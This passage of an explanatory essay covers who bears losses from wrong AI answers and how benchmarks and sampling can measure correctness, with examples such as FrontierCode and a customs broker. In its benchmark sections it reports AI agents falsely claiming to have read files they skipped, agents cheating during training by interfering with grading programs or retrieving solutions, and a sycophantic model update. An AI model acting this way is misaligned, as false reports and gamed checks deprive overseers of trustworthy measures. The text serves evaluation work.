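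American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. This resembles the European distinction between software and information. A wrong answer that costs someone money may therefore fall outside product liability in both places.

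The deployer's customers often have a better claim. Many states let people sue a business for negligent misrepresentation if they relied on false information it carelessly gave them. An American importer could try such a claim against the broker, much as Moffatt did against Air Canada. Under contracts, insurance policies and the law, ordinary financial losses from wrong answers tend to stay with the deployer or its customers.

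### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. A party that has to pay for a loss will prevent it whenever prevention costs less.

The Air Canada decision fits this argument well. The airline could have corrected one chatbot answer, while thousands of passengers would otherwise have had to check it against the policy. In the customs example, three parties could do more:

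| Who acts | Cost | Share of the 50 errors prevented | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model on customs data | $100 | A quarter | $2,500 |
| The tool vendor compares codes with product descriptions | $500 | Half | $5,000 |
| The broker has a second employee check every code | $3,500 | Three quarters | $7,500 |

The developer spends the least per dollar of loss avoided. Its cost is only $100 because that is this broker's share of training spread over many customers. But making the developer alone pay might not produce the best result, because the tool vendor's check is also worth its cost. If both act and the vendor's check catches half of the remaining errors, the loss drops to $3,750. Adding the $600 they spend brings the total cost to $4,350.

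If the broker bears the whole loss and its two suppliers do nothing, the broker will pay for the second employee. The total cost is then $6,000, with $3,500 for the check and $2,500 in remaining losses. The broker prevents many errors, but its suppliers could have prevented them for less. Once both suppliers have acted, the second employee would cost $3,500 and save only about $2,800.

The economist Ronald Coase showed that parties can bargain their way to the cheaper solution regardless of who is legally liable for the loss, as long as bargaining costs little. The broker could pay the vendor $500 to add the check and still be better off. However, small customers accept standard terms, and none would pay alone for training that benefits thousands of others.

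If the whole loss shifted to the tool vendor, the vendor would have good reason to add its check and to press the developer for a better model, but the broker would have less reason to keep its first employee checking the codes. Without that employee, 75 errors would get through even after both improvements, at a cost of $15,000. The argument for the cheapest preventer therefore supports sharing the loss, so that everyone who can prevent errors at a reasonable cost still has a reason to do so.

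Vendors reply that only the deployer knows what the output is for. Anthropic asks customers to judge whether outputs suit their "use case", and OpenAI says how much supervision an agent needs depends on the consequences of the task. The same tariff code could go into a customs declaration or a student's practice exercise. If errors caused a $10,000 loss in every 1,000 tasks, a vendor covering that loss would have to add about $10 to its $1 price per task. Unless the vendor could tell the two uses apart, the student would also pay $11, even though errors in a practice exercise cost nothing.

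This argument is strong for general-purpose models but weaker for specialised products. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Financial Services, so it knows roughly what customers will use them for. In its terms, it still tells healthcare customers to verify the information every time and leaves financial decisions to the user. OpenAI doesn't know the individual patient or investor, which is a good reason for a professional to make the final decision. But it can test how often its products are wrong on typical medical or financial questions, at far lower cost than each hospital or bank could.

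The developers' copyright indemnities follow the same reasoning. The developers chose the training data, so they can control the copyright risk better than their customers can, and they accept much of it. They also influence how often a model is wrong, but they accept almost none of the resulting loss. One reason may be that copyright claims are rare, while a model used millions of times a day will certainly make mistakes.

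Deployers can only prevent errors cheaply if they know how common the errors are. They could learn this by sharing test results, but Anysphere forbids Cursor's customers from giving outsiders benchmark results without everything needed to repeat the test. The rule discourages misleading comparisons, but it also stops a company that tested Cursor on confidential code from sharing the error rate unless it reveals the code.

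It can also be impractical to hold liable the people who could most easily have prevented an error. Those who sent curl false reports could have tested their claims in minutes, with far less effort than the security team needed, but many were strangers, and the volunteers had no practical way to bill them. Stenberg's project instead stopped paying for reports, which removed the reward for sending one that merely looked convincing but also ended payments to people who found real holes.

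## Building a measure that tracks correctness

The customs broker in the previous section can't decide whether a second check is worth $3,500 until it knows how often its AI tool picks the wrong tariff code. Benchmark designers and managers who judge AI by its output need the same kind of figure. All of them can produce it in six steps:

1. Define a correct result for the use at hand.
2. Choose the strongest check they can afford.
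3. Try to get wrong work past the check, and see whether it rejects unusual work that is right.
4. Keep the tasks private.
5. Publish how often the check is wrong.
6. Keep sampling accepted results once the system is in use.

### Deciding what counts as correct

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Many benchmarks claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning, without defining it clearly, and only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that designers define the ability they care about, then test only that ability, on tasks that represent the real work.

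The broker's best definition of a correct tariff code is probably the code that a customs officer would uphold after inspecting the goods, but finding that code is expensive. It would be cheaper to use the codes that the broker's employee approves or the codes on old declarations, but both include errors. The employee approved a tableware code for water filters, and the old declarations contain mistakes that nobody caught. The broker can still use a cheaper definition every day if it occasionally measures how often that definition disagrees with the best one.

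The broker also has to make sure that nothing besides correctness affects the score. A test that fails a correct code because of a missing full stop partly measures formatting. If most of the test invoices are for clothes and the broker handles machine parts, a high score may not predict how well the tool will do on the broker's own invoices. The broker must also decide how much each outcome is worth. A wrong code that carries the same duty as the right one may do no harm, and a tool that refers a doubtful invoice to a person shouldn't score the same as one that guesses wrong.

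### What each check costs and misses

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) judges a check by whether it is cheap enough to use at scale, reflects what the user wants, and is hard to fool. In their view, most checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what the user wants. Using a model as a judge is also cheap and can cover much more, but other models can learn to exploit it. Experts can judge what the user wants and are hard to fool, but they are expensive.

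| Check | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Writing them, since running them is cheap | Situations that nobody thought to test |
| Expert review | Skilled time for every result | Faults the expert overlooks or judges differently from a colleague |
| Model judge | Computing, plus a set of human judgements to compare it with | Wrong work that looks convincing |
| Machine-checked proof | Writing a precise specification and finding a proof | Anything the specification leaves out |

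The weakness of tests is partly arithmetic. Suppose a program fails on a fraction ε of possible inputs, and someone tests it on k inputs chosen at random. As Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, the chance that it passes every test is

(1 − ε)^k.

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 30,000. Programmers rarely choose tests at random, though, and someone who suspects a particular fault can write a single test that finds it. These odds apply to faults that nobody suspects. For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search failed on extremely large lists, a case nobody had tested, because it added two positions together and the sum was too big for the computer to store.

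Experts disagree even with their own projects' decisions. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already merged. Their stricter standard can still greatly change a headline figure. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR also used the maintainers' decisions to recalculate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate fell from about 50 minutes under the automated tests to about eight.

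The Qwen Team measured how well a model can judge whether a coding task is fit to use. The judge could open the project's files and run commands. The team compared its verdicts with people's on two questions and scored it with F1, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of true positives it found (100 is perfect). Versions of the judge scored between 91 and 95 on whether the instructions were clear. The best version scored only 81 on whether the tests matched the instructions, even though it could see the developers' own fix, and about 24% of its positive verdicts were wrong.

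Model judges do better when they can use the work they are grading. The Qwen Team found that length could fool judges that only read a web page's code, while a judge that opened the page in a browser and used it as a visitor would was harder to fool.

A model may also skip part of the review. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted defects in collections of code or documents and asked 12 leading agents to review them. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed the planted defects almost twice as often in runs with false claims as in runs where they went through every file. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should therefore check the log of what it opened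 instead of relying on its report.

### The case for proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues want coding benchmarks to require proofs. Each task would come with a formal specification, which states mathematically what the program must do for every allowed input. The model would submit a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker, which is a small program, would accept the proof only if every step is valid, so a persuasive but faulty argument would be rejected.

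They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on two existing sets of tasks, Verina and VeriBench. Each task is to write a single function in Lean 4, a language for both programs and proofs. If a model's function passed the ordinary tests, the model got up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, with the checker's error messages as feedback. If those failed, it got up to 50 attempts to prove the function wrong by finding an input for which it violates the specification.

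| | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |
| Passed the tests | 142 | 136 | 60 | 44 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

The results don't show that the tests passed any wrong work. Amrollahi and colleagues say that the unproved functions may be correct, and that a counterexample can be harder to find than a proof. A benchmark that required proofs would have rejected 80% of the 142 Opus functions that passed the Verina tests. If all 142 were correct, all of those rejections would have been mistakes. So a proof requirement nearly eliminates false accepts but, with these models, might have produced many false rejects. Models that are better at writing proofs would have fewer correct functions rejected.

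A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. The faulty SymPy repair in the first section would have let the program accept points with imaginary coordinates. If the specification required only that SymPy create every point with real coordinates without an error, the faulty repair would satisfy it, and the proof checker would accept the proof. Somebody would have to add that SymPy must refuse imaginary coordinates, and a person who thought of that could also write a test for it. But one line in the specification covers every imaginary coordinate, while a test covers only the ones it tries.

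Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote specifications by hand for six real bugs from projects in SWE-bench. They report that these specifications distinguish the faulty code from the fixed code, which the projects' own tests did not. But the developers had already found and fixed those bugs, so the researchers knew what the specifications had to cover. Writing a complete specification before anyone has found the bug is much harder, especially for something like a web page. Proofs currently make most sense for small pieces of code that have a precise purpose and could do serious harm if they failed, such as encryption code.

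### How FrontierCode checks a patch

FrontierCode, a benchmark that the company Cognition introduced in June 2026, combines most of these checks. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task.

For every task, the maintainer lists what a good patch must do and marks some requirements as "blockers", which would stop them from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. A patch that clears them all gets a weighted share of the total points, which also depends on matters such as readability. The grader has several ways to check the requirements:

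- **Hidden tests** check that the patch does what the task asks. On complex tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct patch doesn't fail merely because its function has an unexpected name.
- **Tests that must fail on the old code** show whether the agent's own tests can detect the problem. The grader runs them on the project as it was before the patch, and if they pass there, they are useless. A test that always fails would also meet this requirement, so the grader needs to run the tests on the new code as well.
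- **Limits on scope** specify which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A model can also check that the changes stay within one part of a file, such as a single function.
- **A model's review** of the patch covers qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

Before Cognition accepts a task, its author must try to fool the grader with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author then writes a correct solution unlike the original one, to check whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for further ways to cheat. The author also writes four solutions of different quality, whose scores should spread out between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and researchers solve a random selection of tasks themselves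 to check whether the instructions are clear.

Anyone with a test can do something similar. The broker could assign the tableware code to every ceramic product and check the score. If this method gets 70% without using the product descriptions, the test contains too few unusual products.

One published task shows that FrontierCode tests for more than correctness. The agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The user sees the same text either way, but a blocker requires the whole warning to go through the function, because a later change to the function would otherwise affect only the first line. A maintainer would have good reason to refuse the patch, but the flaw wouldn't matter to a buyer who wants to use the program once.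 FrontierCode's scores may therefore understate how much of an agent's code would work for that buyer.

### FrontierCode's scores and its 81% claim

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on all three of FrontierCode's task sets. It scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest, and 51.8% on all 150. If the same setting produced all three scores, Opus averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and about 87% on the easiest 50. Support for Cognition's claim that even the best models struggle therefore depends a lot on which set Cognition quotes. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest set, 7.1 points less than Opus, which is equivalent to three or four perfect solutions.

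Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in grading but describe it in two ways. At the top of their post, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower *false positive* rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they say it produces 81% fewer *misclassification errors* than "other leading benchmarks", counting both wrong work that passes and correct work that fails. These claims differ because a grader that failed every patch would have no false positives but would misclassify every correct patch. They also conclude that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available, but this doesn't follow from either claim, because a ranking's accuracy also depends on how many tasks there are and how the designers chose them.

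Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how benchmarks rank such agents. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the blockers are reasonable. A language model does part of the grading, and Cognition's own researchers studied how often the grader is wrong. Epoch AI lists a revised version on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels it "Not enough info", and takes the scores from Cognition.

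Cognition released a harder version on 27 October. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers. Some new criteria cover "thoroughness", which means meeting requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the user mentions only one, the agent should fix both.

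Criteria like these catch patches that do only what the user literally asked for, but they can also become the kind of hidden requirement that spoiled many tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A requirement is fair if a competent programmer would have inferred it, and the best way to find out is to give the task to one who hasn't seen the answer.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
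|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, so small grading errors are less likely to change the order. SWE-2, apparently one of Cognition's own coding models judging by its name, dropped from third place to sixth. This is some evidence that Cognition did not design the new version to favour its own products. Another explanation for the drop is that developers, including Cognition, had learned to do well on the old version.

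More recent models have hardly raised the top score. *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, an article on the Polish technology site Tabletowo, gives 45.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, 44.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 43.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol. It doesn't name the version of FrontierCode, but the figures fit the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sol came within half a point of Astra on version 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. The listed costs are $44.70 for Fable, $5.97 for Astra and $1.29 for Sol. A buyer would learn more from those costs than from score differences of less than two points.

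### Private tasks and public records

A company that wants to choose an agent for its own code can build a private benchmark from changes its engineers have already made. Snowflake, a data company, built one from 65 merged pull requests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* explains that a language model narrowed down thousands of changes before people validated the tasks. Each task's tests had to fail on the old code and pass with the engineers' fix. Each task also had to pass 11 automatic checks and a review for ways to cheat.

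Snowflake can learn things from these results that it couldn't learn from a public leaderboard. Agents passed 80% of their attempts at changes in Java, but only 55% when a change involved both Java and C++. Snowflake still relies on the tests its engineers wrote, though, so a wrong patch can pass them. It also sells a coding agent, Cortex Code, which had the best result and solved 62 of the 65 tasks. That figure counts a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. An agent that passes half the time would solve 87.5% of tasks by this rule, if its attempts were independent. The rule is reasonable only if the user can tell which attempt was right.

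*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that private evaluations depend on their owners' continued goodwill. A designer under pressure to produce impressive results may also choose examples that favour a particular kind of model. The designer can keep the tasks secret and still publish how they were chosen, how the grader works and how often it is wrong.

Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an "audit trail" that accompanies the score. It would contain:

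- **Review and removals.** The designers state how people reviewed the tasks and what they took out.
- **Hidden requirements.** They list the details that the tests demand but the task doesn't mention, such as the name of a function.
- **Leakage.** They explain what they did to keep the answers out of models' training data and out of the agent's reach.
- **Remaining uncertainty.** They estimate how far the score could be off.
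- **A cleaner score.** If part of the benchmark is more trustworthy than the rest, they report a separate score for it.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. Cognition has met part of that standard for FrontierCode. It has described its reviews, compared its grader's mistakes with those of other benchmarks, and given a score of zero to runs that looked up solutions online. But outsiders can't see the tasks, so they can't check them for hidden requirements. Leakage is also still possible, because the tasks come from public projects. In FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution is the project's own public change in 20% of the tasks.

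When auditors don't publish their full results, others may be unable to correct a benchmark's scores. OpenAI found that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, but Ganhotra notes that the company did not publish its verdict on each task. Other developers therefore can't exclude the tasks OpenAI rejected and recalculate their models' scores.

Estimating a grader's error rates takes some arithmetic, because the designer has to check failures as well as passes. Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 attempts. Experts examine 100 random passes and find ten wrong, then examine 100 random failures and find five correct. (These numbers are invented.)

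| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 540 | 20 | 560 |
| Wrong | 60 | 380 | 440 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The grader passes 60 of 440 wrong attempts (13.6%) and fails 20 of 560 correct ones (3.6%), so it reports a 60% success rate when the true rate is about 56%. Both error rates and the true success rate are estimates, and they could change for a model that makes different mistakes.

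AI can reduce the effort of auditing benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that examines tasks one at a time for gaps in the instructions, weak grading and hidden dependence on the computer's setup. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. Running the reference solution on a fresh machine before grading anyone's work would expose many such faults.

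### Why a check wears out

The Qwen Team argue that every check is only a stand-in for what the user wants, and that training a model to satisfy the check teaches it to exploit the difference. They conclude that no fixed check can stay sufficient as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

Their evidence comes from training their own coding models with tests as the reward and reviewing each run for behaviour that might be cheating. The agent passed the tests in 60.0% of runs overall, and in 72.3% of runs where it had retrieved an existing solution. Most other suspicious behaviour was associated with lower scores. For instance, the agent passed in only 41.5% of runs where it interfered with the grading program, perhaps because agents tend to try this when they are stuck.

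The Qwen Team then filtered out bad tasks and monitored the agents for cheating. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these shares add up to the whole score, the score fell from 68.8% to 61.1% despite the rise in honest solutions, and someone who saw only the score would have concluded that the changes had done harm.

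These results show that a fixed set of tests can fail badly when developers train on it, and that better checks can repair much of the damage. They don't prove that every check must eventually fail. As further support for that claim, the Qwen Team cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it does what it should. Amrollahi and colleagues cite the same theorem but argue that proofs avoid the problem, because a proof only has to show that one particular program is correct. A stronger model can't get a false proof past a sound proof checker, but it may get better at finding gaps in the specification, so the specification is the part that needs rebuilding.

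Users can't always tell whether they got what they asked for, so their satisfaction is an imperfect measure of correctness. The Qwen Team consider users the most faithful judges, because users know what they wanted, and improved their models by training on signs of users' satisfaction. But OpenAI also trained its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings.

### Sampling accepted work

Once a system is in use, its owner can estimate how much wrong work gets through by checking a random sample of accepted results more thoroughly than usual. Suppose an experienced customs specialist re-examines 200 of the broker's declarations from the past month and finds six wrong codes. The estimated error rate is 3%.

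The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%. At a true error rate of 1.1%, a sample of 200 would contain six or more errors only about one time in 40, and at 6.4% it would contain six or fewer about as rarely. The interval includes 5%, the broker's true rate in the previous section's example. If each check takes 15 minutes, the sample will take 50 hours of the specialist's time. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point either way would take roughly 1,100 checks, or 275 hours.

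Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If 1% of all results were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be

0.99^300 = 4.9%.

If a sample of 300 results contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, an estimate found by dividing three by the sample size. For a company that handles a million results a year, 1% would be 10,000 errors.

The owner can check expensive results more often, but then has to correct for it. Suppose the broker handles 1,000 valuable shipments and 9,000 ordinary ones. The specialist checks 100 of each and finds five errors among the valuable shipments and one among the ordinary ones. That is again six errors in 200, but the overall rate isn't 3%, because the sample contains far too many valuable shipments. The correct estimate is

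(5% × 1,000 + 1% × 9,000) / 10,000 = 1.4%.

Valuable shipments would account for about 50 of the 140 expected errors, even though they are only a tenth of the total.

The specialist will also miss some errors. The broker can estimate how many by secretly adding declarations with known mistakes, much as Smyth and colleagues planted defects for agents to find. If the specialist finds three-quarters of the planted mistakes, then finding six real errors in 200 declarations suggests there are about eight, an error rate of 4%. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, this correction will be too small.

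The broker should also draw the sample itself, after the work is finished. A vendor that chooses which results to check can pick easy ones, and a vendor that knows the selection in advance can take more care with those results.

### Signals that arrive later

Some errors are discovered only when a customer complains or a team has to change the code again. Complaints and repeat changes take little effort to track, and they can reveal problems that a specialist missed. But each can also become less frequent without any improvement in the work.

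| Signal | What it can reveal | How the number can improve anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Changes that a team had to undo | Developers fix faults with new changes instead |
| Repeat complaints | Answers that didn't solve the problem | The company makes complaining harder or records each complaint as a new case |
| Refunds | Mistakes that cost customers money | Staff turn down valid claims |
| Time needed for the next change | Code that works but is hard to build on | Teams choose easier changes |

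Tests run on the day of delivery can't show how hard the code will be to build on. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, by the head of a software company, describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark designed to measure this. Agents repeatedly extended their own programs as requirements changed, over 93 stages in 20 problems. No agent solved any problem from start to finish. Needless or repeated code increased in 89.8% of runs. In 80% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already too complicated. These trends suggest that later changes would become slower and riskier, but they don't measure how much time a person would lose.

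A manager can make these signals harder to game by using them to choose what to investigate rather than setting them as targets. A team with few reverts but many urgent repairs may be fixing faults without recording the fixes as reverts, and reviewing a random sample of its changes would show whether this is happening. If customers of one product stop complaining but also stop buying, the manager could call some of them to ask why.

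Errors in recent work also take time to appear. If customs usually takes two months to question a declaration, September's declarations will look better than June's at the end of September, even if the tool has got worse. The broker should compare each month's work after the same delay, for example by counting the errors found within 90 days of filing. Because of this delay, the broker also needs the specialist's monthly sample to find out sooner whether a change has made the tool worse.
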